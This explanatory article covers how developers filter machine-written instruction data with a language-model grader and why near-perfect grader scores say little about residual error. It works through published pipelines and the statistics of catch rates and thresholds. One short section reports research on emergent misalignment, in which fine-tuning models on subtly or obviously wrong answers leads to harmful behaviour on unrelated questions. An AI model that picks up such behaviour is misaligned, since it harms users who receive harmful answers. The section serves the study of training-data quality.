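# Filtering synthetic instruction data with a language-model grader, and what scores near the maximum show

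## Synthetic instruction data and why it is filtered

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, a model gains most of its knowledge by learning to predict the next word across a very large body of text. A pre-trained model continues text well but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. This is often instruction data, which consists of instructions paired with responses that carry them out.

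People wrote the early collections of instruction data or adapted them from older datasets. Now a language model often writes the examples, which makes the data synthetic. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes synthetic data as having moved from a niche technique to a core component of training. Machine-written examples contain mistakes, so many developers filter them. A second model, or the same model in a second role, scores each example, and a program discards those with low scores.

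### Fine-tuning on instructions and responses

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) includes a pair that shows how small an example can be. The instruction asks for the length of a given word, in this case "hello", and its number of vowels. The response is "Length = 5, Number of vowels = 2".

During fine-tuning, the model receives the instruction, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make the response more probable, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of data selection, describes the standard set-up, in which the instruction serves as context and only the response counts towards the error that training reduces. The procedure does not test whether the response is correct. If the response had said that "hello" has three vowels, training would have made that wrong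 answer more probable.

### Generating examples in bulk

The generator, the model that writes the examples, needs something to start from. Wang and colleagues started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates wrote by hand. At each step, a program drew eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two machine-written, and prompted GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, to add new ones to the list. GPT-3 then wrote a response for each new task, along with any input the task needed. Simple rules removed instructions that closely resembled existing ones or mentioned images or graphs, and responses that only repeated the input. The remaining instructions went into the pool, and the process repeated until the 175 tasks had grown to 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked instances.

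None of those rules tests whether a response is correct. One of the paper's authors read a random sample of 200 instances that had passed them and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the responses were correct and acceptable. Every part was valid in 54% of the instances.

A few months later a Stanford group showed how cheap the method had become. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, took the same 175 seeds and a stronger generator, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and produced 52,000 pairs for less than $500. Fine-tuning a small model from Meta on them cost less than another $100. In a blind comparison by five of the authors, the result won 90 times against text-davinci-003 and lost 89 times. It also made fluent mistakes, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which is Dodoma. (That was an answer from the finished model, so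 it does not prove that the same error sat in the training data.)

Generation can start from topics or documents as well as from seed examples. In *STELLAR-E* (2026), the generator proposes topics, a filter removes some, and the generator writes instructions and answers for a random selection of the rest. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) starts from human-written text on web pages. A model writes an instruction that each text could answer, then selects the best of the resulting pairs.

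The document route now works at a much larger scale. In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) used it to make more than a billion pairs. They turned about 18 million real user queries into templates with blanks, matched the templates to web documents, and had a model fill in the blanks and extract an answer from each document. One template reads, in effect, "what effects does [a medical condition] have?" The pipeline matched it to a mailing-list message about flossing, filled the blank with diabetes, and took the answer from the message. Most developers use instruction data for fine-tuning. Patel and colleagues used theirs to pre-train models from scratch, but they made and filtered the pairs in much the same way.

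### What a wrong example does

The *Self-Instruct* data worked even though nearly half of the sampled instances had a fault somewhere. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on it raised the model's score on unfamiliar tasks, measured by word overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9. Wang and colleagues argue that a partly correct example in the right format still gives useful guidance. That is plausible for a model that could barely follow instructions before, since format was a large part of what it had to learn.

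Errors in fine-tuning data seem to do more harm when the model is already capable. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that when just 10% of the fine-tuning data was incorrect, technical performance and safety both dropped sharply compared with the original GPT-4o. The concern about safety comes from emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad answers in one narrow field leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning GPT-4o on incorrect advice produced this effect, and subtly incorrect advice produced slightly more of it than obviously incorrect advice.

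*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) complicates that last finding. Fine-tuning on mildly wrong mathematics led to 4% misaligned answers, compared with more than 60% for the most wrong dataset. The proposed explanation is that the damage depends on how strongly the model retains the true answer after training. It is therefore unsettled whether subtle errors, presumably the hardest to filter out, are also the most harmful. These experiments also used deliberately wrong answers, and the scattered mistakes of a generator meant to answer correctly may do less harm.

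### Kinds of bad example

Qin and colleagues define a good instruction as clear, accurate and explicit, and a good response as correct, coherent and pertinent. The table shows six examples that fall short of this standard, all based on one invented instruction: "At what temperature does water boil at sea level, and why is it lower on a mountain?" A good response would give 100 °C and explain that air pressure falls with height.

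| Kind of fault | Invented illustration | What it takes to notice |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The response gives 90 °C for sea level. | Outside knowledge |
| Unsupported claim | The response adds that four cooks in five forget to allow for altitude, and gives no source. | Reading shows that the source is missing; finding out whether one exists takes outside knowledge |
| Unanswered part | The response gives 100 °C and stops. | Reading alone |
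| Irrelevance | The response explains how a kettle switches itself off. | Reading alone |
| Self-contradiction | The response says that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain, and later that it has to get hotter there before it boils. | Reading alone |
| Ill-posed instruction | The instruction is only "Why is it lower there?" | Reading alone, as a rule |

The last row needs its qualification because some instructions are ill-posed because they assume something false. For example, "Why does water boil at a higher temperature on a mountain?" seems fine to a reader who doesn't know that water boils at a lower temperature there.

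Real datasets mix different kinds of flaws. For *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) manually checked samples from three instruction datasets, including Alpaca. One Alpaca response gives the mean of five numbers as 6.4, although its own working shows 34 divided by 5, which is 6.8. A reader can catch this error by redoing the arithmetic, without any outside facts. Another instruction asks for ten fruits in three categories without naming the categories. A third asks for a summary of a newspaper article but supplies only a web address, and the response summarises the article anyway. A reader can see that the article's text is missing, but would have to open the article to check whether the summary is accurate.

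Checks that require outside knowledge are hard to automate. Unless developers attach documents or a search tool, the scoring model can use only what it learned in training, and if it shares a misconception with the generator, it will not flag the false statement. Attaching the source document makes unsupported claims easier to catch, because the scoring model can compare the answer with the document. Patel and colleagues used the source document this way, requiring at least 80% of the text in each of their model-written training answers to come directly from it. But a faithful excerpt repeats any errors in its source. The accuracy of the answer about diabetes, for example, depends on what whoever wrote the flossing message knew.

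### Why people do not read everything

Reading the 52,000 pairs in Alpaca at one minute each would take one person about 870 hours, or five months of full-time work. A billion pairs would take more than 8,000 working years.

A minute is also optimistic. Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that even expert readers sometimes missed crucial details and changed their verdicts after group discussion. The group annotated only part of each dataset because the datasets were so large. *Towards Next-Generation LLM Training* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), an overview of current practice, lists scoring by a language model as a common way to filter data, alongside fixed rules. People inspect representative subsets, partly to check the quality of the automatic scores.

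### From score to decision

The model that does the scoring is the grader. Other names for it in the literature are "LLM-as-a-judge" and "verifier". A typical filter works like this:

1. The developer writes a prompt that sets out the criteria, such as accuracy and relevance, and says what each score means.
2. A program inserts one instruction and its response into the prompt, with the source document if there is one, and sends it to the grader.
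3. The grader writes a verdict that includes a number, and the program reads off the number.
4. The program compares the number with a threshold. It discards the example if the score is below the threshold and keeps it otherwise.

The number is a pointwise score, meaning that the grader scores each example on its own instead of comparing two responses and picking the better one. *FineInstructions* uses a small model called Flow Judge as the grader, with a scale from 1 to 5 and a threshold of 4. The developer chooses the threshold. Raising it can only shrink the dataset, and it removes good examples with middling scores along with the bad ones.

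Some pipelines have the grader accept or reject each example instead of scoring it, and try to repair those that fail. *Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemma 4 31B to write examples and then, in a separate call, to accept or reject them. Acceptance rates ranged from single-digit percentages to the high nineties, depending on the kind of task. *Mimir* also ran the model over OpenHermes, an existing synthetic dataset of 1,001,551 conversations. The model left 46.0% unchanged and wrote acceptable replacements for flawed answers in another 45.7%, and the remaining 8.3% were discarded. The grader therefore found fault with more than half of the dataset, but this is one model's judgment, and the true share could be higher or lower.

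Graders pass some bad examples and reject some good ones. Suppose a generator writes 100 examples, 80 good and 20 bad, and the filter sorts them as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Kept | Discarded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good examples | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Bad examples | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Three rates describe the outcome:

- The catch rate is the share of bad examples that the filter removes. Here it removes 12 of 20, or 60%.
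- The false rejection rate is the share of good examples that the filter removes: 16 of 80, or 20%.
- The residual error rate is the share of bad examples among those that passed: 8 of 72, or about 11%.

The residual error rate matters most to whoever trains on the data. It is easy to confuse with the share of bad examples that passed the filter, which here is 8 of 20, or 40%. The residual error rate depends on the generator as well as the grader, since a worse batch leaves more errors behind at the same catch rate.

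A developer who runs the filter sees only the totals in the bottom row of the table (72 kept and 28 discarded) and a score for each item. To split those totals into good and bad, the developer needs an audit, in which people or another trusted method check a random sample. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues ran a similar check when preparing the second version of their training data. They drew 100 random samples from each dataset and replaced the instruction datasets that the check flagged with repaired versions.

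## Published filters and the criteria they score

A filter's developer has to decide what the grader should look for, what text to give it, and what minimum score to accept. Published pipelines differ on all three. An early one, from materials science, is documented well enough to follow these choices from start to finish.

Song, Miret and colleagues (2023) wanted a language model that specialised in materials science but had little suitable text to train it on. *HoneyBee* describes the pipeline they built, MatSci-Instruct, which used three commercial models. ChatGPT wrote the examples and Claude scored them. The group then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on the examples that passed, and GPT-4 scored the answers of the resulting model, HoneyBee.

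ChatGPT's prompts combined topics such as superconductors with tasks such as summarising. About three quarters of the 52,658 first-stage examples also included a passage from a research paper. One passage is about the magnetoelectric effect, a link between a material's magnetic and electrical behaviour. The instruction is a question about how the researchers verified this effect in extremely thin layers. The response, which matches the passage, is that they measured the material's tunnelling resistance while varying the temperature, magnetic field and voltage.

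### The four criteria in HoneyBee

Claude gave each example four scores from 0 to 100, each from a separate prompt. The table lists the paper's definitions, the text that each published prompt supplied, and the evidence that a grader would need.

| Criterion | Definition | Text in the prompt | Evidence a grader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The claims agree with known facts or credible sources, and evidence supports them. | Response only | Knowledge of the field, and the source passage if the response reports what a study did |
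| Relevance | The text relates directly to materials science. | Response only | The text and a general idea of the field |
| Completeness | The response addresses the whole task, including all sub-questions, with both depth and conciseness. | Passage, instruction and response | All three texts, and enough knowledge to notice what is missing |
| Reasonableness | The text is logically consistent, with no obvious contradictions. | Response only | The text alone |

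The accuracy prompt instructed Claude to compare the text with known facts or credible sources but included no sources, so Claude could rely only on its training. In the magnetoelectric example, a grader without the passage could judge whether the measurement was a plausible way to verify the effect, but not whether this study had used it, unless the grader recalled the paper from training.

The accuracy prompt also left out the instruction, so a true statement that answered the wrong question could earn 100 for accuracy. It could also earn 100 for relevance, which was scored against materials science rather than the instruction. Only the completeness prompt included both the question and the answer.

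All four prompts specified "the strictest grading standard" and instructed Claude to return only a score. Programs could read this output easily, but it included no explanation for a person to check later.

### What passed the filter

An example passed if its four scores averaged at least 95 and none was below 90. These are Claude's mean scores for the first stage of training data.

| Criterion | Before filtering | After filtering |
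|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.45 | 100.0 |
| Relevance | 86.01 | 100.0 |
| Completeness | 88.80 | 99.98 |
| Reasonableness | 97.75 | 100.0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that the filtered data, with scores near full marks, is significantly more trustworthy. However, the scores in the right-hand column are the same ones used to choose which examples to keep. The filter's rule guaranteed an overall mean of at least 95, however good or bad Claude's judgments were.

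The surviving examples' mean scores were well above that minimum. The rule allowed scores in the nineties, but if Claude gave whole-number scores, a mean of 99.98 for completeness implies that at most about one surviving example in 40 scored less than 100. The paper does not report how many examples the filter discarded.

The group also had two graduate students in materials science score 50 randomly selected examples on the same four criteria, and compared their scores with those Claude and GPT-4 gave the same examples. The correlation between the students' scores and each model's was above 0.6 on every criterion and as high as 0.8 overall. (A correlation of 1 means the scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they show no such pattern.) The students and the models broadly agreed about which examples were better. But 50 is a small sample, and the paper does not report how many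 of the 50 the students considered wrong. A correlation can also be high when a grader misses many errors, as the next section explains.

### GPT-4's scores of the finished models

GPT-4 scored finished models' answers to new test instructions from the same pipeline. It did not score the filtered training set. It used three of the criteria and left out relevance.

The last column of the table gives zero-shot scores on MatSci-NLP, a benchmark of materials-science tasks with known answers, such as finding the names of materials in a text. Zero-shot means the models were not trained on the benchmark. The scores are micro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the correct labels it finds.

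| Model | Accuracy | Completeness | Reasonableness | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7b | 78.81 | 90.36 | 97.64 | 0.064 |
| Llama-13b | 84.22 | 91.22 | 98.33 | 0.059 |
| Alpaca-7b | 81.35 | 92.01 | 98.49 | 0.101 |
| Alpaca-13b | 86.24 | 92.17 | 98.80 | 0.145 |
| ChatGPT | 92.55 | 98.74 | 99.84 | 0.233 |
| HoneyBee-7b (final) | 91.95 | 95.78 | 99.90 | 0.271 |
| HoneyBee-13b (final) | 98.11 | 97.00 | 99.89 | 0.417 |

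These models' reasonableness scores range only from 97.64 to 99.90, although the best benchmark result is seven times the worst. The two HoneyBee models differ by 0.01 in reasonableness but score 0.271 and 0.417 on the benchmark. Accuracy scores vary much more, from 78.81 to 98.11, and follow the benchmark order fairly closely.

The reasonableness scores may still be right, because the benchmark mostly tests whether a model can extract and classify information, and a model can be poor at that while writing consistent prose. Some of the weaker models may also have failed to answer in the required format. But a reader who saw only a reasonableness score of 98 would have almost no idea how capable the model was.

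The group also used GPT-4's scores to guide the training. When HoneyBee answered badly, ChatGPT wrote more examples aimed at the weakness, and the group trained the model again, for three stages in all. GPT-4's final scores are therefore not an independent measure of the improvement. HoneyBee-13b's benchmark score is a better measure, and it rose from 0.320 after the first stage to 0.417 after the third. Claude's filter may also have helped. Without the filter, HoneyBee-13b scored 88.76 for accuracy, compared with 94.17 for the first-stage model with it, though GPT-4 was again the judge.

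### SciQAG: accuracy as agreement with a source

A year later, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SciQAG*, adapted these criteria for questions and answers drawn from research papers. Their generator wrote ten pairs from each of 22,743 papers in physics, chemistry, materials science and energy. The pairs had to make sense to someone without the paper, which called for an extra criterion. The group named the full set RACAR, after the initials:

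- **Relevance:** the question asks about information in the paper.
- **Agnosticism:** the question does not depend on the paper's figures, tables or other context.
- **Completeness:** the answer covers all relevant aspects of the question and makes good use of the paper's details.
- **Accuracy:** the answer matches the facts in the paper, and evidence in the paper supports its claims.
- **Reasonableness:** the answer is logically coherent, without contradictions.

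The prompt gave GPT-4 the paper itself for every criterion except agnosticism. The grader could therefore look up what the study did, which HoneyBee's accuracy prompt did not allow. This also means that accuracy was scored as agreement with the paper, including any mistakes in it, rather than as truth.

Wan and colleagues used GPT-4 to filter only their test set, which came from 1,200 of the papers. They removed any pair that scored below 3 on any criterion, which left 8,531 of 12,000 pairs. For the training set, they used a much simpler rule and removed every pair containing "this paper" or "this study", which left 179,511 of 215,430. About 95% of the finished dataset therefore never went through the GPT-4 filter.

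It is also unclear how strict that filter was. The main text describes a scale of 1 to 5, on which a threshold of 3 is the midpoint. But the prompts in the appendix use a scale of 1 to 3, on which the same rule would keep only pairs with full marks on all five criteria.

The group also ran a simple check without a grader, in which a program searched the source papers for the numbers in the answers and found 99.15% of them. Invented numbers therefore seem to have been rare, but an answer can still attach a number from the paper to the wrong quantity.

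Reasonableness scores were also near the maximum here. When GPT-4 graded answers to the test questions on a scale of 1 to 5, GPT-3.5's answers averaged 4.9895 and GPT-4's own averaged 4.9896. According to the paper, even a perfect RACAR score "does not guarantee that the generated answer is entirely accurate ...".

### More recent filters

Later pipelines apply the same idea to very different data. *AQUA* (Narisetty, Kattamanchi and colleagues at Kurma AI, 2025) filtered questions and answers about fish farming. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) selected examples that teach reasoning models to handle harmful requests. *NATURAL REASONING* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) made 2.8 million difficult questions from web documents and tested a filter on a science subset.

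Such filters also help to build tests. *ChronoPlay* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generated questions about three video games to evaluate systems that look up answers in documents. The table compares these filters with the two older ones and with *FineInstructions*, the billion-pair dataset from 2026.

| Source | Grader | Scores per example | Rule for keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Claude | Four, from 0 to 100 | Average of 95 or more, none below 90 |
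| Wan and colleagues (test set) | GPT-4 | Five, from 1 to 5 (or 1 to 3) | None below 3 |
| Yuan and colleagues | A language model | One yes/no verdict | Yes |
| Wang, Tu and colleagues | GPT-4o | Three, with a maximum of 10 | 10 on all three |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4o | One, from 0 to 2 | 2 |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | One, from 2 to 5 | 4 or more |
| Patel and colleagues | Flow Judge | One, from 1 to 5 | 4 or more |

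Some of these pipelines, such as HoneyBee, use a generator and a grader from different companies. ChronoPlay used GPT-4o for both, so self-preference may have affected its scores, a problem discussed in a later section.

### One score or several

Giving each pair a single score takes fewer calls to the grader than scoring each criterion in a separate prompt. The final AQUA dataset has about three million pairs, so four separate prompts per pair would have required at least twelve million calls. But separate scores show what kind of fault the grader found, and they may be more reliable. Wan and colleagues report that their criteria seemed to work better when the grader assessed them one at a time.

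Averaging a grader's scores across criteria lets strong scores make up for a weak one. Suppose an answer is relevant, complete and consistent but contains a false statement, and the grader gives it 80 for accuracy and 100 for everything else. Its average of 95 would satisfy the first half of HoneyBee's rule, but the filter would remove it because the second half requires at least 90 on each criterion.

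Using a minimum can also reject more good examples, because each extra criterion is another chance for the grader to fail one wrongly. If a grader wrongly failed 5% of good examples on each of five criteria, and these mistakes were independent, it would reject 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of good examples. In practice the mistakes probably overlap, which would make the figure lower.

A yes/no verdict suits questions that have a definite answer. Yuan and colleagues had a model extract a reference answer from the source document where possible. A grader then decided whether a new response agreed with it, and 7,646 of 12,349 examples passed. A mismatch does not show which answer is wrong, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that some of their reference answers may be unreliable. A model trained on the filtered set scored 32.15% on a set of hard science questions, almost the same as the 31.82% scored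 by a model trained on the full set.

A numerical scale is more flexible because a developer who has stored the scores can raise the threshold later without running the grader again. This is useful only if the scores above the threshold differ from one another. In HoneyBee's filtered data, the scores hardly differed, even though the scale had 101 possible values.

### What the top score means

Filters that use the same scale can score different criteria. *FineInstructions* defines a 1 as an irrelevant or off-topic answer and a 5 as one that addresses the query without extraneous, vague or repetitive content. A false answer can fit the description of a 5 if it is concise and on-topic, so a high score is mainly evidence that an answer is focused. However, Patel and colleagues found that the grader also removed answers with no basis in the source document, and that filtering improved their models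 overall.

The name of a criterion can also mislead. One of the three criteria in *STAR-1* is called "reasoning accuracy" but is defined as whether the reasoning is logical, coherent and consistent with the final answer, which is close to what HoneyBee calls reasonableness. The other two are whether the response is helpful, honest and harmless, and whether it applies the right safety rules. Honesty may cover some factual errors, but none of the three criteria is a direct check of facts.

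Yuan and colleagues selected source documents by having a model rate each one on four scales, including technical correctness. The paper's example of a suitable document has full marks for complexity and for reasoning. The example does not mention the correctness score, so a document could fit that description and still be wrong.

*ChronoPlay* gave its grader the official game documents behind each question and had it check that they fully supported the answer and that the question fitted its topic and task type. The grader gave one score from 0 to 2 for all of these criteria, subject to a few fixed rules. For instance, any yes/no question scored 0, however good its answer was. A low score therefore does not always mean that the answer was wrong.

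### Keeping only full marks

*STAR-1* and *ChronoPlay* both keep only examples with a perfect score, so the average score after filtering is also perfect. *STAR-1* started with 40,961 harmful requests, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote the reasoning and answers. GPT-4o gave full marks on all three criteria to 2,368 of the resulting examples, or about 6%. *STAR-1* then cut these to 1,000 to balance the types of request and their sources.

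Two models trained on 1,000 of the top-scoring examples gave safe answers an average of 11.9 percentage points more often than the same models trained on 1,000 medium-scoring ones. This shows that the top-scoring examples were better training material on the whole, but not how many of them had faults.

He and colleagues had three experienced players check 210 question-and-answer pairs from a dataset in which every pair had scored 2 out of 2. On average, the players judged 97.3% of the answers correct for *Dune: Awakening*, 93.2% for *PUBG Mobile* and 92.3% for *Dying Light 2*. The error rate was therefore about 3% to 8%, despite the full marks. That is a good result for synthetic data, and the grader had access to the source documents.

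Retrying may have let extra errors into this pipeline's data. When a pair failed, the system tried another question on the same topic until one passed. An ordinary filter would leave few examples on topics the generator handled badly. Retrying fills those topics anyway, and more of the pairs that pass are likely to be mistakes the grader missed.

The same group ran another test that shows what strict grading can cost. They used GPT-4o to judge 150 answers from a question-answering system, with a prompt that demanded "zero tolerance" for factual errors, and compared its verdicts with the majority vote of three experts. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

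| | GPT-4o passed | GPT-4o failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts passed | 80 | 43 | 123 |
| Experts failed | 1 | 26 | 27 |
| Total | 81 | 69 | 150 |

GPT-4o caught 26 of the 27 bad answers but rejected 43 of the 123 good ones, a false rejection rate of 35%. According to He and colleagues, this tradeoff is reasonable for a benchmark. It might also suit a developer who can cheaply generate more data. But if the rejected good answers are mostly long or unusual, a strict filter will make the dataset less varied.

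### Where thresholds come from

Few of these papers explain their thresholds. Song and colleagues call theirs "preset", and Wan and colleagues say that users can choose their own. Wang, Tu and colleagues wanted a small dataset because earlier work had obtained good results with about 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and keeping only examples with full marks brought them close to that size. None of the three groups based its choice on how many bad examples it had measured getting through at a given score.

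In *AQUA*, Narisetty and colleagues tested three candidate graders against fish-farming experts, who had rated about 10,000 pairs from 2 to 5. They chose a version of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on expert-approved examples. It matched the experts' score exactly in 63.1% of cases, compared with 48.3% for the ordinary GPT-4.1 and 45.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its scores were slightly higher than the experts' on average, at 4.18 compared with 4.06.

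These figures say something about the threshold, too. The chosen grader was within one point of the experts in 91.7% of cases, so in the other 8.3% it was at least two points away. On a whole-number scale from 2 to 5 with a threshold of 4, two scores that far apart always fall on opposite sides. The grader and the experts would therefore have made opposite decisions about at least 8.3% of the pairs. They would also have disagreed wherever one gave a 3 and the other a 4. (The numbers are not entirely consistent. With whole-number scores, these rates imply an average error of at least 0.45 points, but the paper reports 0.42.)

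Some of those disagreements would let bad pairs into the training data, and others would discard good pairs. The agreement figures do not separate the two, so they do not show what share of bad pairs is caught or what share of good pairs is rejected.

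## What a top score can show: the probability argument

If you know a filter's catch rate, its false rejection rate and the share of bad examples in the batch, you can calculate how many errors survive. Doctors use the same arithmetic to interpret a screening test.

### The residual error rate

Suppose a generator writes 10,000 examples, of which 20% are bad. The filter catches 70% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. (These rates are invented. A later section reports measured ones.)

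- Of the 2,000 bad examples, the filter removes 1,400 and passes 600.
- Of the 8,000 good examples, it removes 800 and passes 7,200.
- In total 7,800 examples pass, and 600 of them, or 7.7%, are bad.

Write b for the share of bad examples before filtering, c for the catch rate and f for the false rejection rate. Then:

residual error rate = b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The top of the fraction is the bad examples that pass, and the bottom is everything that passes.

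Cutting the error rate from 20% to 7.7% is a real improvement. But the result depends heavily on the batch. Here is the same grader, with the same catch rate and false rejection rate, at work on batches of different quality:

| Bad examples before filtering | Residual error rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 7.7% |
| 46% | 22.1% |
| 90% | 75.0% |

The 46% row matches the *Self-Instruct* sample, in which 54% of instances were valid in every part. A dataset can easily contain some questions that the generator gets wrong 90% of the time, although the 90% row looks extreme for a whole dataset.

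Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect in financial data, where they could check every item against official calendars. A program scanned the prices of US stock-index futures on three sets of candidate dates and recorded each sudden move as an economic announcement. On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, where every candidate was real, none of the program's 126 detections was false. On first Fridays, where 82% of the candidates were real, 9.0% of the detections were false. On a run of business days in the middle of each month, where about 10% of the candidates were real, 81.7% of the detections were false.

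Averaging the first two results would have led to an estimate of about 4.5% false detections in the third set, but the formula predicted 82.3%. The perfect result on the Federal Reserve's dates could not show whether the program would reject a false candidate, because that set contained none. A developer who tests a grader only on topics the generator handles well has the same problem.

The 90% row also shows the risk of retrying until an answer passes, as *ChronoPlay* does. If the generator gets a question wrong nine times in ten, three quarters of the answers that pass are wrong.

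Checks by human experts fit this pattern. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic verifier accepted a solution. The experts judged 28% of the accepted solutions faulty when the model had needed two attempts, 35% when it had needed three or four, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. *NOVA* (2026) describes the limiting case for systems that search for new discoveries. If the verifier's error rate stays fixed while valid new candidates run out, invalid ones eventually make up most of what it accepts.

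### The same calculation as odds

The calculation is easier to do in one's head with odds. Before filtering, the worked example has 2,000 bad examples and 8,000 good ones, so the odds that a given example is bad are 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then gives:

odds of bad after a top score = odds of bad before × P(top score if bad) / P(top score if good)

"P" stands for probability, and a "top score" is any score high enough to pass. Bad examples pass 30% of the time and good ones 90% of the time, so the fraction is 0.3/0.9, or one third. Before filtering, the odds of bad to good are 1 to 4. Multiplying them by one third gives 1 to 12, which matches the 600 bad and 7,200 good examples that passed.

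Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio, and it captures all the evidence the score provides about whether an example is good. If bad examples are as likely to pass as good ones, the ratio is 1 and even a top score is no evidence that an example is good.

The ratio also determines whether a stricter threshold helps. Suppose the worked example used a scale of 1 to 5, and the developer raises the threshold from 4 to 5. The result depends on which examples scored a 4.

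| Threshold | Bad examples that pass | Good examples that pass | Ratio | Examples kept | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 7,800 | 7.7% |
| 5, if a 4 usually meant a suspected error | 10% | 60% | 0.17 | 5,000 | 4.0% |
| 5, if a 4 had nothing to do with errors | 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 5,200 | 7.7% |
| 5, if a 4 usually meant a long or cautious answer | 24% | 60% | 0.40 | 5,280 | 9.1% |

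In the third row, the developer discards 2,600 examples and gains nothing. In the last row, the stricter filter makes the dataset worse, because the grader takes a point off careful answers for their caveats but gives full marks to false answers stated confidently.

If most examples already have the maximum score, a developer cannot narrow them down by raising the threshold. Selecting 1,000 examples from 7,000 with full marks requires either another criterion or a random choice, and a random choice does not change the expected error rate. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives a small example with four answers of true quality 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the grader gives all four the top score, a random pick has an expected quality of about 0.74, well below the 0.90 of the best answer.

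The same rule also works when quality is graded on a scale rather than as good or bad. *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses it to estimate how many examples with a given score deserved a different one. Suppose 30% of a batch deserves a 5, and the grader gives a 5 to 90% of those examples and to 40% of the rest. Then 27% of the batch has a deserved 5 and 28% has an undeserved one, so slightly more than half of the 5s are too high. Many of the overrated examples may still be decent. In one from the paper, the grader gave a 5 and a person gave a 3 because the response lacked detail.

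### Why the average of a filtered set shows little

As with *HoneyBee*'s rule, a threshold guarantees a high average score by itself. If a program assigned whole scores from 1 to 5 at random and kept the 4s and 5s, the kept examples would average about 4.5, but the share of bad ones would be about the same as before filtering.

Errors that the grader misses also don't lower the score. Pang and colleagues give an example in which a model was asked which part of Donald Trump's body a gunshot injured in 2024. The response denied that anyone had shot him. A person gave it 1 out of 5, since the correct answer was his ear, but GPT-4 gave it 5, presumably because its training data ended before the shooting. That 5 counts as much in a dataset's average as a 5 for a correct answer.

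Two datasets can therefore have the same average score but very different error rates. For example, one generator might write about well-known facts and another about a specialist field, where the grader misses more errors.

| | Well-known facts | Specialist field |
|---|---|---|
| Bad examples before filtering | 5% | 30% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 10% |
| Scores of the examples that passed | 95% got 5, 5% got 4 | 95% got 5, 5% got 4 |
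| Average score | 4.95 | 4.95 |
| Residual error rate | 1.2% | 19.2% |

In both datasets, one example in twenty lost a point and still passed. The average reflects only those lost points, which may have been for errors or for trivial faults such as wordiness. An average of 4.95 would limit the error rate to 5% only if the grader never gave a bad example full marks, and readers need to know whether that is true.

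### Correlation and range restriction

A correlation between the grader's scores and people's scores, like those reported for *HoneyBee*, is better evidence than an average score because it checks the grader against people's judgments. But the correlation can rise even as the catch rate falls.

In the worked example, the correlation between being good and passing the filter is 0.58 (counting each as 1 for yes and 0 for no). A second grader that never rejects a good example but catches only 60% of the bad ones would pass all 8,000 good examples and 800 bad ones. The residual error rate would rise from 7.7% to 9.1%, but the correlation would also rise, to 0.74. This is because the second grader keeps 800 more good examples than the first, which raises the correlation by more than the 200 additional missed errors lower it.

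Correlation also doesn't measure leniency. If a grader added ten points to every score, its correlation with people's scores would stay the same, but more examples would clear a fixed threshold. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score Brazilian student essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on the same essays. With the same threshold, those two models would keep very different sets of essays.

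Filtering creates a further problem, which psychologists call range restriction. Once a developer has removed the low scorers, the remaining scores lie closer together and are a weaker guide to quality. If the developer selects on the score itself, the new correlation is:

r = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

Here ρ is the correlation between score and true quality in the whole batch, and r is the same correlation among the examples kept. The ratio u is the standard deviation (a measure of spread) of the kept examples' scores divided by the standard deviation of all the scores.

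For normally distributed scores, keeping the top fifth gives a u of about 0.47. If ρ is 0.8, the correlation in the top fifth is 0.8 × 0.47 / √(0.36 + 0.64 × 0.22), or about 0.53. The scores account for a share of the variation in quality equal to the square of the correlation, which is 64% in the whole batch but only 28% in the top fifth. If ρ is 0.6, the correlation in the top fifth is 0.33.

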